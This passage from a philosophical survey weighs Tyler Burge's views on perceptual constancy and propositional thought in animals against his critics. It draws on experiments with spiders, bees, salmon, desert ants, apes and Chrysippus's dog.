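They also found no simple rule that explained the choices. Perhaps a spider looks from the lure back along the rod to where it meets the floor, then heads for that spot. It would then have to remember only one place rather than a whole route. But it would still have to see which rod led to the lure and act on that after the lure had gone out of sight. Cross and Jackson (2016), in *The Execution of Planned Detours by Spider-Eating Predators*, ran this kind of test on fifteen species, using a tower surrounded by water, which these spiders avoid.

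The detours are better evidence of memory than of constancy, because each spider made its choice from a single viewpoint. An experiment on how jumping spiders judge distance comes closer to what Burge needs. The retinas of a jumping spider's large front eyes have several layers, so an image that is sharp on one layer is blurred on another, by an amount that depends on the object's distance. Takashi Nagata and colleagues reported in 2012 that spiders jumped accurately at flies in green light but fell short in red light. The eye focuses red light further back, which creates the same blur as a nearer fly in green light. The experimenters could therefore explain the short jumps by saying that the spider saw the fly as nearer than it was, and the same mechanism explains why it usually gets the distance right.

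### Colour for bees, size for fish

A bee looking for a yellow flower has to recognise it in sunshine, under leaves and at dusk, although the light reaching its eyes from the flower changes. Suppose a coloured patch reflects 40% of blue light and 20% of green. In light with 100 units of each, it reflects 40 units of blue and 20 of green. In greener light, with 50 units of blue and 150 of green, it reflects 20 of blue and 30 of green, so green now dominates. But if the scene as a whole reflects half of each colour, the average also changes, from 50 units of each to 25 of blue and 75 of green. In both lights, the patch reflects 0.8 times the average amount of blue and 0.4 times the average amount of green, so an eye that adjusts to the average can respond to the patch in the same way.

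In 1988, Werner, Menzel and Wehrhahn trained honeybees to find sugar water on one patch of a many-coloured display and then changed the colour of the lighting. The bees still mostly chose the patch they had learned, although it now sent different light to their eyes.

In a 2014 article on where mind begins, Burge cites evidence from Adrian Dyer that some colour constancy in bumblebees arises in the retina, with almost no further processing. From this he argues that perception does not need consciousness, since any consciousness would probably come later. But the example also creates a difficulty for him. In the lecture that Barcellos translated, he says that non-perceptual systems, even sophisticated ones, rely on general techniques of weighting and averaging, whereas perceptual systems do something more specific. Dividing the light from a patch by the average for the scene looks very much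 like a general technique. Burge could reply that it is perceptual because it separates one specific property, colour, from variation in the lighting. That seems the better answer, but it means judging a sense by what it separates rather than by how elaborate its workings are.

Among vertebrates, the archer fish is a good example of size constancy. It shoots insects off overhanging plants with a jet of water. The angle a target fills in the fish's view depends on distance as well as width, and light bending at the water's surface distorts the view from anywhere but directly below. Stefan Schuster and colleagues showed in 2004 that archer fish can learn to pick out targets of a particular width, even in new positions, where a fish that had learned only a certain angular size would have failed.

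Burge thinks that some arthropods and most reptiles, amphibians, fish, birds and mammals perceive by sight, and that the sonar bats, whales and dolphins use to locate things also involves constancy. Animals differ in which constancies they have. Birds and bees, for example, tend to have colour constancy, while many mammals seem to lack it.

### The amoeba and the salmon

An amoeba moves away from bright light. A nearby lamp lights it just as brightly as a lamp four times as strong and twice as far away, and the amoeba cannot tell the two apart. Biologists can explain its movement without saying that it mistook a distant lamp for a near one. Burge, Begby and Byrne all accept that such simple responses are not perception.

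Salmon are harder to classify. They learn the chemical character of their home stream before or during their journey to the sea, remember it for years and follow it upstream as adults. Gross summarises Burge's explanation of this ability in *Perception and the Origins of Temporal Representation*. A salmon's head moves from side to side as it swims, sampling the water, and the fish turns towards the side where the scent is stronger. Its internal state comes to correlate with the direction of the stream, but Burge holds that this explanation does not require the salmon to represent that direction.

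The salmon keeps its heading while the water around it changes, which is a constancy of some sort, but Burge says that it only mimics direction constancy. He cannot settle the matter by definition because, as Gross points out and Burge accepts, a constancy counts as perceptual for Burge only if it depends on operations over representations. Constancy is therefore not an independent test for disputed cases, and Burge has to show that biologists can explain the salmon's behavior without appealing to representation.

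Burge suggests that an animal probably perceives a source if it can tell the source's direction and distance without taking successive samples. No known state of the salmon's sense of smell gives it both direction and distance. Endre Begby replies that Burge is generalising from vision. He thinks salmon smell meets Burge's own basic definition of objectification, which requires only a state that is about something beyond the animal's private or immediate stimulation. The salmon picks out a particular scent from a complicated and shifting mixture, treats it as a sign of its stream and uses it to reach its breeding ground. Many populations also stop for long periods on the way, though the scent reaches them constantly, so they are not simply reacting to it.

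Begby is right that the salmon's failure to locate the source proves little. Burge allows that an animal could perceive colours without representing any spatial relations, so he cannot require smell to give direction and distance. Coliva adds that salmon seem to treat a smell as the same whether it is strong or weak. The long stops, however, are weaker evidence than Begby thinks. They show that a salmon's response to the scent depends on its other states, such as whether it is ready to breed, but a simple organism's response to a chemical might also depend on whether it is hungry.

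An experiment from the 1970s illustrates the remaining dispute. Allan Scholz, Arthur Hasler and their colleagues exposed young salmon to one of two artificial chemicals, and about a year and a half later added the chemicals to two streams that flow into Lake Michigan. Most of the returning fish they caught had entered the stream with the scent they knew. Begby could say that these fish mistook the stream for their home. Burge could say that they followed a chemical they had learned, and that calling this a mistake does not help predict where they will go.

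Better evidence would be a case like the black and white papers, where the same stimulation leads to different percepts. If the same mixture of molecules at an animal's nose could smell like either of two things, depending on the background, and this usually helped the animal identify the source correctly, scientists would need to mention accuracy to explain its sense of smell. Begby cites laboratory research suggesting that smell has its own constancy mechanisms, which separate odours from their background. Carvalho (2014), in *Olfactory Objects*, also argues that smell represents odours and attributes qualities to them, and Barwich and Smith (2022), in *From Molecules to Perception*, share Begby's complaint that philosophers have built their theories of perception almost entirely on vision.

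In the lecture that Barcellos translated, Burge answers that whether smell and taste involve perceptual constancies is an empirical question, and that if they do, those senses have perceptual aspects. He prefers to classify particular capacities rather than whole senses. Tasting salt, for example, seems to him mere registration, but feeling where on the tongue a taste is depends on a perceptual sense of the body. This answer concedes Begby's general point, and Burge can exclude the salmon only as long as the evidence supports him.

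### How an ant finds its way home

Desert ants search for food over open ground and then run more or less straight back to a nest they cannot see. They do this by path integration, which means keeping track of how far they have gone in each direction. Suppose an ant walks 30 m east, 40 m north and 10 m west. It is then 20 m east and 40 m north of the nest, so the way home is 20 m west and 40 m south:

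(30, 0) + (0, 40) + (−10, 0) = (20, 40), so the way home is (−20, −40).

The straight-line distance is √(20² + 40²), or about 44.7 m, in a direction about 27 degrees west of due south. The ant only has to update a running total as it goes, using the sky as a compass and some measure of distance, so it doesn't have to remember the three parts of its walk.

If someone picks the ant up before it starts back and puts it down 100 m further east, it will walk the same 44.7 m in the same direction and search for its nest 100 m east of where the nest is. Real desert ants make this mistake. In 2006, Wittlinger, Wehner and Wolf let ants walk 10 m to a feeder and then lengthened the ants' legs with stilts. On the way back, the ants went about 5 m too far. When the experimenters shortened the legs instead, the ants stopped a little over halfway. Ants that made both journeys on altered legs got the distance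 about right, which suggests that they measure distance by their strides.

According to Coliva, Burge holds that neither path integration nor navigation by beacons and landmarks requires an animal to perceive spatial relations. One can describe the ant's running total as a quantity that grows on the way out and shrinks on the way back, and say that the ant begins to search when the total reaches zero. This description predicts both mistakes without mentioning accuracy, so we need not say, though it is natural to, that the ant on stilts misjudges how far away its nest is.

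But Burge may not be able to rule out representation in the ant just by describing its navigation as geometry, because he counts seeing distance by turning the eyes inwards as perception, and that can be described as geometry too. A viewer looking into a stereoscope sees an object where there is none, and the displaced ant likewise searches for its nest where its running total reaches zero, although no nest is there. If the viewer's visual system represents an object at a certain distance, it is hard to see why the ant's total does not represent a nest.

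Even so, the ant would not be *perceiving* its nest, because nothing from the nest affects its senses. In *Reply to Block*, Burge counts psychological maps for navigation among capacities that are neither perceptual nor propositional. If path integration is one of these capacities, ants represent where their nest is without perceiving it or having a belief about it. This view seems the most plausible, though it attributes more to the ant than Burge requires.

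### Is Burge's standard too high?

Wolfgang Schwarz thinks that Burge frees perception from excessive intellectual demands but imposes them on everything else. For Burge, belief is propositional and requires a general ability to reason, so spiders and bees have no beliefs. Schwarz argues that Burge therefore can't explain the spiders' detours. A spider walking towards a hidden lure must represent where the lure is or which way to go. If it can represent things only by perceiving them, Burge has to say that it still perceives the lure when the lure is out of sight.

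Burge doesn't have to say this. *Reply to Block* states that short-term perceptual memory, perceptual anticipation and the states that guide action all accompany perception, even in very simple animals. The spider can therefore remember what it saw without having a belief about it. Burge did not write this as an answer to Schwarz, but *Origins of Objectivity* had already said that memory links what an animal perceives to what it does later. The passage in *Reply to Block* also helps answer Schwarz's complaint that perception has no function in an animal without beliefs and desires, because perception can guide action directly. Burge still says much less about what a spider wants than about what it sees, and a full explanation of a hunt needs both.

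Schwarz also objects that Burge makes constancy necessary for content by stipulation, and so denies content to sensations of smell, heat and cold. If a person holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, the water feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second. The water has only one temperature, so at least one of these sensations seems to misrepresent it. Burge can answer that each sensation registers how the skin of that hand is warming or cooling, and that there is an error only if the person forms a belief about the water.

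The charge of stipulation is not quite fair. In the lecture that Barcellos translated, Burge presents the claim that all perceptual systems have constancies mainly as an empirical conjecture about the systems that exist. He says he is not defining perception by constancy, which would be circular. The conjecture would be false if scientists had to attribute accuracy conditions to a sense without constancies to explain it. Schwarz makes a stronger objection when he points out that biologists attribute content to the visual states bees use in flight, and that Burge dismisses this without asking why they do so. But Burge's claim is narrower than Schwarz makes it sound. He denies that bees rely on perception while flying fast along a route, but he does not deny that they perceive flowers.

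### Does a perceiver have to represent time?

In one respect, Burge may ask too much even of perception. He argues in *Origins of Objectivity* that anything that perceives must also be able to represent time. The argument, in outline, is as follows:

1. An animal that perceives must be able to use what it perceives.
2. It cannot always do so at the very moment of perceiving.
3. It therefore needs memory to connect an earlier perception with a later use.
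4. This requires sensitivity to the order of events.
5. When such sensitivity works together with perception, it amounts to representing time.

Gross challenges the argument with imaginary creatures. One glows when it sees light, and the state that constitutes its seeing also makes it glow. It uses its perception immediately, so it needs no memory. If Burge replies that real use must involve a delay, he has to explain why the delay matters. Gross imagines two species with the same visual system, one of which responds after a tenth of a second and the other immediately. It would be very odd to say that only the slower one sees.

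He also describes a creature that does respond with a delay. A tenth of a second after it sees red, it opens an orifice and absorbs a nutrient. It is full after two seconds, and the nutrient remains available for at least five seconds after the colour appears, so it finishes feeding with almost three seconds to spare. We can explain its success completely without supposing that it represents the red as being there *now*. Burge attributes content only where an explanation needs it, so by his own rule he should not attribute temporal content to this creature.

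This objection is hard to answer, and Burge does not appear to have replied to it in print. *Reply to Block* repeats that perception always comes with memory and anticipation, but it does not defend the claim against cases like these. The dispute has little effect on which actual animals count as perceivers, because Gross accepts that probably all actual perceivers can represent time. He finds it convincing that a bee does so when it returns for sugar water at the same hour the next day. In 2025, Alexander Davidson and colleagues reported that bumblebees can also learn whether a long or a short flash of light marks the sugar. If Gross is right, Burge is wrong that perceivers must be able to represent time, even though nearly all of them can.

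### Does a bee that sees also believe?

Schwarz thinks that Burge is too strict about belief, and Alex Byrne goes further, holding that perception itself involves belief. Byrne argues that perception helps animals find food, shelter and mates, plausibly by giving them knowledge of their surroundings, and that whatever knows something also believes it. Bees can learn their way through mazes and tell two objects from three, so it seems natural to say that they know things, and therefore believe them.

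People do not always believe what they see. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has measured them. Byrne thinks this person has two contradictory beliefs and acts on the correct one. Simpler animals, he thinks, always accept what they perceive, so they would have gained no evolutionary advantage from a separate step between seeing something and accepting it. Since evolution usually modifies existing traits, human perception probably still includes belief.

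Burge's general reason for rejecting this view is that perceptions and propositions differ in structure. According to a 2010 lecture abstract published by the Institut Jean Nicod, the general element in a perception helps to single out a particular thing, whereas a proposition also contains a predicate that does not do this. *Reply to Block* adds that propositional structure goes with an ability to make inferences. A bee that sees a yellow flower has a state with the structure "that yellow flower", and the colour experiments do not suggest that it also has one with the structure "that flower is yellow".

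Burge does not seem to have answered Byrne directly, and to some extent they mean different things by "belief". Byrne does not require a believer to reason well, respond to evidence or be able to justify anything. Explaining why bees return to the right patch does not require choosing between the two views. But Byrne's claim that simple animals never resist their senses needs more support than he gives it. An animal that has learned to ignore a harmless model of a predator may still see the model as it did before, in which case it no longer accepts what it sees.

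Whether Byrne or Burge is right matters a great deal for Davidson. If Byrne is right, the honeybees that found their patch under changed lighting refute the language requirement, because they perceive and therefore believe. If Burge is right, the bees show only that perception doesn't require language, and someone who accepts all the experiments on spiders, bees and fish can still deny that any creature without a language believes anything.

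## From perception to propositional thought: predication and inference

To think that a flower is yellow, or that it is not, a bee would need a state with a different structure from its perception of the flower. In *Steps Toward Origins of Propositional Thought* (2010), Burge describes that structure and argues that apes and some other animals have thoughts of this kind, citing their reasoning as evidence.

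### "That round thing" and "that thing is not round"

A person who sees a round plate and a person who judges that the plate is round may represent the same plate and the same shape, but their states combine the two differently. Another way to explain why perception is not propositional is that we see objects, whereas we judge that something is the case. In a passage that Aguilera quotes, Burge says that this view "has things backwards".

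In "that round thing", the attributive "round" helps to single out the thing. In "that thing is not round", the words "that thing" single it out on their own, and "round" occurs without applying to anything. Burge calls this use pure predication. Affirmative thoughts also contain pure predicates. Quilty-Dunn (2020), in *Concepts and predication from perception to cognition*, illustrates this with "That table is brown", where "table" helps to single out the table but "brown" does not. The thinker still characterises the table as brown, so the difference from "that brown table" is easy to miss. Burge's argument therefore relies mainly on thoughts in which the thinker does not apply the attributive.

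Most of his examples use the word "body" to mean a physical object. Someone who thinks that every planet is a body calls planets bodies without singling out any planet. Someone who thinks "that smudge on the hill is not a body", or that it is either a body or a shadow, uses "body" in a longer description of the smudge without calling it a body. Someone who denies that anything non-spatial is a body is not describing any particular thing.

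Coliva lists further differences between perceptions and propositions. Drawing a conclusion is normally something we do, whereas visual processing is automatic. We also cannot perceive what logical words express. For example, a person can see a cup on the left and a cup on the right, but cannot see what "or" means in "left or right".

Remembering something out of sight is not propositional thought either, because an ape that remembers a grape behind a screen still uses the attributive for grapes to characterise something it singled out earlier.

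### Burge's argument from inference

Burge's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A creature has propositional thoughts only if it is capable of pure predication.
2. A creature that reasons with "not", "or" or "if" uses attributives without applying them to anything it has singled out, so it is capable of pure predication.
3. Some animals reason in this way. They infer by exclusion (p or q; not p; so q), and do so about different subject matters.
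4. So some animals have propositional thoughts.

The argument starts from Burge's account of propositional thought. Nobody can observe predication directly, so he uses inference to tell experimenters what to look for. He concentrates on inference by exclusion partly because the pattern "if p then q; p; so q" is hard to test without words.

Burge's main examples are Call's studies, in which apes see that one cup is empty and choose the other. Aguilera sets out Burge's reasons for thinking that the apes deduce where the food is. The apes draw on more than one sense, which Burge thinks rules out an explanation by simple association. Each part of the syllogism also corresponds to something in the task. Finally, apes exclude possibilities when working out where an object is, what caused something, or whether an object still exists. Burge thinks that different psychological principles govern these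 topics, and that the shared pattern must therefore come from something more general, namely logic.

### Does perception already contain predicates?

Quilty-Dunn agrees that predication is important but denies that it begins with thought. He argues that the visual system represents each object it tracks with separate elements for the object and for its features. In a study by Melissa Kibbe and Alan Leslie, six-month-olds watched two objects disappear behind screens. They did not notice when the first object hidden came back with a different shape, but they did notice when it had vanished. They seemed to remember that an object was there even though they had forgotten its shape.

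An experiment with adults is more relevant to Burge. When an object near the point where people were looking changed its orientation, their visual systems had trouble treating it as the same object. The same change farther from that point caused no trouble, although people could still report the orientation. Quilty-Dunn infers that the percept had changed from something like "that left-facing object" to "that object is facing left". Guppies and jumping spiders can tell small numbers of things apart, which he takes as a sign that they use the same kind of object representation. If he is right, even these animals have representations with propositional structure, whether or not they can reason with them.

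The adult experiment is good evidence that some attributives in perception do not help to single anything out. But the visual system still applies "facing left" to an object in view. Burge's argument relies on the use of an attributive without applying it, which in perception would require something like a percept of an object as *not* facing left. The experiment does make his affirmative examples less useful, so his argument is stronger when it relies on "not" and "or". If "brown" is a pure predicate in "That table is brown" only because it does not help to single out the table, "facing left" seems to be one as well.

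In *The Situational Structure of Primate Beliefs*, Cheng (2016) agrees with Burge that primates may have beliefs but denies that these beliefs are propositional. He thinks they are relations to states of affairs, which consist of things, properties and relations. A chimpanzee's belief might relate it to a situation made up of a dominant male and his distance from some food. A state of affairs contains the thing itself rather than a way of thinking about it, which would explain why it seems odd to ask, as Davidson did about the dog, under which description the animal thinks of something.

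Cheng also cites chimpanzees trained to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order. As soon as a chimpanzee touched the 1, masks covered the remaining numerals, yet the chimpanzees remembered their positions better than people did in the same test. He infers that chimpanzees store information differently from us, though he admits that this bears only indirectly on belief. The example of the round plate raises a larger difficulty for his view, because we can say which situation a belief is about without settling how the animal represents it. Cheng allows that primates may represent states of affairs, but even if they do, Burge can still ask whether those representations contain pure predicates.

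### Negating a whole thought

Aguilera accepts that apes deduce where the food is, but she objects to Burge's argument on the basis of a difference between two kinds of negation. Let *a* be something in front of the ape, F mean "is a cup", and G mean "holds food". The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

- Fa ∧ ¬Ga: *a* is a cup and does not hold food.
- ¬(Fa ∧ Ga): it is not the case that *a* is a cup that holds food.

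If *a* is a plate of food, the first formula is false and the second is true. In the first, "not" applies to a single predicate, so the thinker must be able to separate "holds food" from the rest of the thought. In the second, "not" applies to everything in the brackets, so logicians can write the formula as ¬P, whatever P contains. Aguilera argues that an ape needs only this second kind of negation. It could form a content of the sort perception already provides, such as "that cup with food in it", and reject it as a whole. The result would resemble a memory or an expectation, neither of which Burge counts as propositional.

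Inference by exclusion is valid whatever p and q contain, as Burge acknowledges. The apes' success therefore does not show what structure their thoughts have.

Burge treats both kinds of negation as pure predication, because the thinker does not take "holds food" to apply to the cup in either case. He could add that only a sentence-like content can be negated, since "it is not the case that that cup with food in it" is ungrammatical. But we cannot learn from English grammar what an ape's mind can do. A percept can be inaccurate, so an ape might be able to reject one without first turning it into a sentence. Burge's examples are all English sentences, so they cannot rule this out. Aguilera therefore has a strong case against inferring predication from deduction alone.

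She also argues that if apes had pure predicates, we should expect them to use those predicates in other ways, for example in general thoughts or in metaphors such as "money is blood". Nothing in Call's studies suggests that they do. She draws here on a tradition in which understanding a predicate means knowing what it would be for anything to have the property, which is a higher standard than Burge's definition sets. An ape might be able to think that there is no food in a cup, using "food" as a pure predicate, without being able to think that all food spoils.

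### Present and absent

José Luis Bermúdez proposes that animals reason by exclusion without using negation. On his account, an animal represents pairs of contrary properties, such as presence and absence. An ape that looks into the left-hand cup and finds it empty represents the food as absent from that cup, rather than thinking that it is false that the food is there. It is then disposed to expect the food in the other cup. Bermúdez calls such reasoning "proto-logic".

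Contraries differ from negation. Black and white are contraries because a thing cannot be entirely both but can be neither, as when it is grey. "Not black" covers grey as well as white. Someone who understands "not" can apply it to any thought, while a creature with only contraries needs a suitable opposite for each property.

Burge objects that Bermúdez must add a new pair of contraries, and dispositions to go with it, whenever animals exclude something new. He thinks this misses the single ability behind all the cases. The objection is weak for presence and absence, since that one pair covers food, predators and mates in any place. It is stronger when the animal is not trying to locate something. For example, an ape that finds that one of two levers does nothing, and infers that the other releases the food, would need a contrast between working and not working. Whether the list of pairs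 becomes implausibly long depends on how many kinds of exclusion apes can manage, and we can find that out only by experiment.

### Chrysippus's dog

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, writing in the third century BC, is supposed to have described a dog that follows its prey to a place where the path divides into three. The dog sniffs two of the paths, finds no scent and immediately runs down the third without sniffing it. It seems to have reasoned by exclusion, as the apes may have done with the cups.

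In *Chrysippus' dog as a case study in non-linguistic cognition*, Rescorla (2009) explains the dog's choice without attributing deduction to the dog. Drawing on robotics, he suggests that the dog has a cognitive map, an internal representation of how places are laid out, and assigns probabilities to the prey's possible locations. The following figures are only illustrative.

Suppose the dog initially gives each path a probability of 0.5. It sniffs the left-hand path, and its nose never misses a fresh scent. The chance of finding no scent there is then 0 if the prey went left and 1 if it went right. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives:

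P(left | no scent) = (0 × 0.5) / (0 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0

The two probabilities have to add up to 1, so when one falls the other rises. The probability that the prey went right is therefore 1, and the dog runs right without having used a representation that means "or" or "not".

The method also works when the evidence is less clear. If the dog misses a fresh scent one time in ten, the probability that the prey went left becomes 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09, and the probability that it went right becomes about 0.91, so going right is still the dog's best choice. If there are three paths and the dog never misses a scent, each path starts with a probability of one third. When the dog finds no scent on the first path, the other two rise to one half each, and when it finds none on the second, the third rises to 1.

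Rescorla defends an intermediate position, on which animals without language think, but very differently from people. Human propositional attitudes have logical form, and people make deductions that depend on it, whereas the dog's map has no logical form.

Burge replies that deduction has an "all-or-nothing character". But probabilities of 0 and 1 are just as all-or-nothing, so a dog with a perfect nose will behave the same on either account. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, adds that we cannot tell what kind of inference a creature has made from how confident it is. A mathematician can be unsure of a long but valid proof, while people are almost certain that the sun will rise tomorrow even though they cannot deduce it. Whether a dog hesitates therefore does not show whether it has deduced something.

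Burge also accuses Bermúdez and Rescorla of assuming, without good reason, that a creature cannot deduce anything unless it has a language or can think about thoughts. This assumption may explain why they looked for alternatives to deduction, but their explanations could be correct even if it is false.

### What a map can represent

Burge's main objection to Rescorla is that maps represent only spatial relations. If an animal also excludes possibilities about causes, or about whether an object still exists, it needs something other than a map.

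A paper map shows how much a creature could represent without sentences. A church symbol at a point on the map represents a church in the corresponding place, and moving the symbol represents the church as being somewhere else. But every symbol on the map has a position, so the map applies every attributive to some place and contains no pure predicates. A mapmaker can leave a church out, but needs a special convention to show that there is no church in a place, or that there is a church either here or there.

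The probabilities the dog assigns make up for this limitation, and they do not have to concern places. An animal could assign probabilities to possible causes, or to each of two rivals being dominant. A diagram of who outranks whom can also work much like a map without representing space. In a chapter on baboons in a collection edited by Lurz (2009), Elisabeth Camp warns that theorists have neglected alternatives because they assume that thought must be either like pictures or like language. Burge's objection therefore succeeds against a purely spatial map, but not against every account on which animals weigh possibilities.

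If animals can weigh possibilities about any subject, however, they have much of the generality that Burge regards as the hallmark of logic. Rescorla would then have to explain why this is not reasoning with "or" and "not" in another form. He could answer that the animal has no separate elements meaning "or" and "not" that it could use in other thoughts.

### How general is animal reasoning?

Burge's replies to both rivals depend on his claim that animals reason by exclusion about different subjects. Aguilera doubts that they do, because in her view the location, causes and permanence of objects all belong to one subject, the physical world. Burge would have to show that an ape able to exclude a cup can also exclude something of a quite different kind. For example, if only two other apes could have taken its food, and it saw that one was asleep and then blamed the other, it would be using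 exclusion in its social life.

Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth's work on vervet monkeys gives some support to Aguilera's doubt. Within their group, the monkeys behave as though they can combine relationships, for instance by inferring that A outranks C from the fact that A outranks B and B outranks C. They do not readily behave this way with other species or inanimate objects. The psychologist David Premack similarly noted that meerkats teach their young to handle food and nothing else. Aguilera borrows the philosopher Susan Hurley's description of animals as occupying "islands of rationality".

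Aguilera admits that her case rests largely on missing evidence, and research on people makes her contrast less sharp. In a test by the psychologist Peter Wason, people see four cards and must decide which to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most choose wrongly. The correct choices are the vowel and the odd number, because only those cards could break the rule. When the rule was instead that a sealed letter has a 50-lire stamp, most people chose correctly. Melis concludes that ordinary people's deductions seldom depend purely on logical form.

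People can still learn to solve the abstract version of Wason's test and apply the same rule to any subject. Call's studies do not show that apes can do this. Burge could drop the demand for generality and say, as Aguilera allows, that an animal can reason deductively within a single domain. But he would then lose his main reason for preferring deduction to contraries or maps as an explanation.

### The generality constraint

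Even if animals can reason about several subjects, they may not be able to recombine the parts of their thoughts freely. Gareth Evans proposed a standard for such recombination, the generality constraint, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). If someone can think that *a* is F and has the concept of being G, they must also be able to think that *a* is G. If they can think about *b*, they must also be able to think that *b* is F. For example, a person who can think that the cat is hungry and that the dog is asleep can also think that the cat is asleep and that the dog is hungry. Someone with ten concepts of particular things and ten concepts of properties could therefore think a hundred simple thoughts.

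There is a good reason for some requirement of this kind. If a creature could think that the cat is hungry, but could not think anything else about the cat or think of anything else as hungry, we would have no grounds for saying that its thought had two parts. Evans made an exception for predicates that do not suit their subject, so in his view a thinker need not be able to think that the number seven is asleep. Camp rejects this exception.

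Burge's definition of pure predication requires less than Evans does. For example, an ape might be able to think that there is no food in a cup without being able to combine the concept of food with every other concept it has. Camp, by contrast, thinks that having concepts requires actively recombining them without a stimulus to prompt each combination. She calls a creature that responds only to what its senses present a "passive reactor". Aguilera cites Camp's view that even the higher mammals find free recombination very difficult and can think of a particular thing as having a property only to the extent that they have encountered it with that property.

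Jacob Beck's argument concerns the approximate sense of number that people share with many animals. With this sense, how well a creature can tell two quantities apart depends on their ratio. Coliva mentions that infants of six or seven months can distinguish 8 objects from 16. Suppose a creature can tell quantities apart only if one is at least twice the other. It can represent 8 as fewer than 16, and 10 as fewer than 20, but not 8 as fewer than 10. All the parts of the last comparison seem to occur in the first two, yet the creature cannot combine them. This failure would be surprising if the creature's states had the structure of sentences.

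A creature that responds differently to 8 and to 20 represents quantities somehow, even if, as one could object, it has no separate concepts of 8 and 10 and so the constraint does not require it to compare them. Beck's argument suggests that it represents quantities without freely combinable concepts. The argument is persuasive for the sense of number, but it does not show that an ape's thoughts about food and cups, if it has any, are equally restricted.

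In another chapter of the collection Lurz edited, Peter Carruthers argues that even some invertebrates meet a reasonable version of the constraint. He thinks the strong version is too strict, and that a concept needs to combine with only some of a creature's other concepts. Honeybees are a natural example because they communicate the direction and distance of different resources. A bee that can represent nectar 200 metres to the north and water 300 metres to the east can presumably also represent water to the north and nectar to the east. A further chapter argues that honeybee navigation is systematic in this way, and that a language of thought best explains it.

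Carruthers seems to be right about bees on the weaker version. But the example does not show that bees have propositional thoughts in Burge's sense, because a map can also represent nectar in one place and water in another, and then the reverse. To show that a bee had a pure predicate, an experimenter would have to find the bee using its concept of nectar for something other than representing where nectar is.

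Quilty-Dunn objects to defining concepts by what a creature can do with them. He describes a creature that has all the concepts for a complicated thought but too little working memory to assemble it. If a memory implant would let it form the thought at once, he argues, the creature had the concepts all along. The example shows that failing to combine concepts does not prove that a creature lacks them. But it gives only limited support to defenders of animal thought, because a creature that stores concepts and can never combine them has no propositional thoughts.

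### What human language may add

Words make it easy to think about things that nobody has singled out. A person who has seen only a few planets can still say that every planet is a body. A diagram with an arrow from each animal to the one it fears can show particular fears, but the sentence "every animal fears something" states the general fact without showing any of them. Logicians call words such as "every" and "some" quantifiers. Aguilera thinks that quantification is what lets people detach a predicate from the things they have found it to fit, and so reason across unrelated subjects.

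Language may also make concepts easier to recombine. The word "blood" stays the same whether a speaker puts it next to "cut" or "money", so people can combine ideas they have never encountered together. This fits Frege's suggestion of 1882 that symbols free people from what their senses present. If limited working memory stops some creatures from combining concepts, words could help by giving people something to keep in mind while they assemble a thought. This doesn't show that recombination must begin with language, since people may have found words useful because they could already combine concepts.

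Language also allows people to examine their reasons. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists reflection and authoritative knowledge of one's own mind among the apparently uniquely human powers that Burge investigates. Some philosophers go further and hold that making an inference always requires taking the premises to support the conclusion. If this means the thinker must believe that the premises support the conclusion, the requirement leads to a regress that Lewis Carroll noticed in 1895. The belief becomes a further premise, so the thinker must also believe that the enlarged set of premises supports the conclusion, and so on.

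Melis suggests that a feeling could take the place of this belief. In experiments on uncertainty, people and other animals judge whether a pattern of dots is dense or sparse, and can skip a trial to avoid the penalty for a wrong answer. Both tend to skip the borderline cases, as if they felt unsure. An ape might similarly feel that an inference was going well without thinking about its reasons. But such feelings are unreliable. Someone who argues "if p then q; q; so p" may feel as certain as someone who reasons validly, and has to consider the form of the argument to find the mistake.

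## Experiments on reasoning without language

Burge's case for propositional thought in apes rests on their success in Call's two-cup task. Deduction would explain that success, but so would several simpler processes. To tell these explanations apart, psychologists have added more cups, let apes bet on their choices, and given them conflicting clues. Others have studied people who do not yet have a language or have lost one.

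### Two cups

Instead of showing the thirty apes that a cup was empty, Call's experimenter sometimes shook the cups, so that one with food in it rattled. As a group, the apes succeeded even when the experimenter shook only the empty cup, although silence helps only an animal that expects food to rattle. Control tests showed that the apes did not simply like noisy cups or dislike silent ones, and Call concluded that they understood that the food caused the noise.

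According to *Logical reasoning by a Grey parrot* (2019), some individuals of almost every species tested have passed the basic test, and so have 17-month-old human infants. Either deduction is widespread among animals or the test does not require it.

In Call's *Inferences by exclusion in the great apes* (2006), apes saw two foods on a platform before identical containers covered them. The experimenter then took one food out, showed it to the ape and threw it away. The apes tended to choose the container that still had food in it, even when the experimenter had removed the other food behind a barrier. They never saw an empty container in that case, which counts against the explanation that they were simply avoiding one. But the apes knew from the start what was in each container, so they did not have to reason from a premise containing "or".

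In *The "avoid the empty cup" hypothesis* (2022), Call tested whether apes choosing between cups were only avoiding empty ones. The experimenter hid food under one of two cups behind a barrier, while a third cup stood empty in plain view. He then removed one of the hidden cups and showed what was under it. If that cup was empty, the apes preferred the other hidden cup to the third cup. If it had held the food, they had no preference. An animal that was only avoiding empty cups would have treated the two remaining cups alike in both cases.

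Schubiger and colleagues used a test without empty containers. They offered seven chimpanzees and five orangutans a choice between an intact breadstick and a broken one, with the middle of each covered. The experimenter slid one end of each stick, which moved the far end only if the stick was intact. At first only one ape reliably chose the intact stick. After watching uncovered sticks move, four of the eight apes still in the study did so.

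Later, the apes learned that a loose piece from under a cover was a sign that the stick there was broken. In the last experiment, the experimenter put a loose piece under the *intact* stick's cover and showed it to the ape. She also pushed one end of the broken stick inwards, which she could not have done with an intact one. Four of seven apes chose the intact stick in 81% to 97% of trials, although avoiding the loose piece would now have led them to the wrong one. The sample is small, and the apes needed experience before they succeeded. Still, the experiment suggests that some apes can work out an object's hidden properties as well as its hidden location, which gives Burge some of the variety he needs.

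### Maybe here, maybe there

Even an ape that expects food in the right-hand cup after learning that the left one is empty may only have kept track of two possible places and eliminated one. Such an ape drops "maybe left" and acts on "maybe right". If it never connects the two possibilities, ruling out the left cup does not make it any surer that the food is in the right one, whereas an ape that used deduction would become surer.

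In 2020, Brian Leahy and Susan Carey proposed a still simpler explanation, the "minimal model", in which an animal or a young child imagines one place where the food could be and takes this guess to be a fact. If the guess turns out to be wrong, it makes another. Leahy and Carey think children need to learn words for possibility before they can fully grasp that something may or may not be so.

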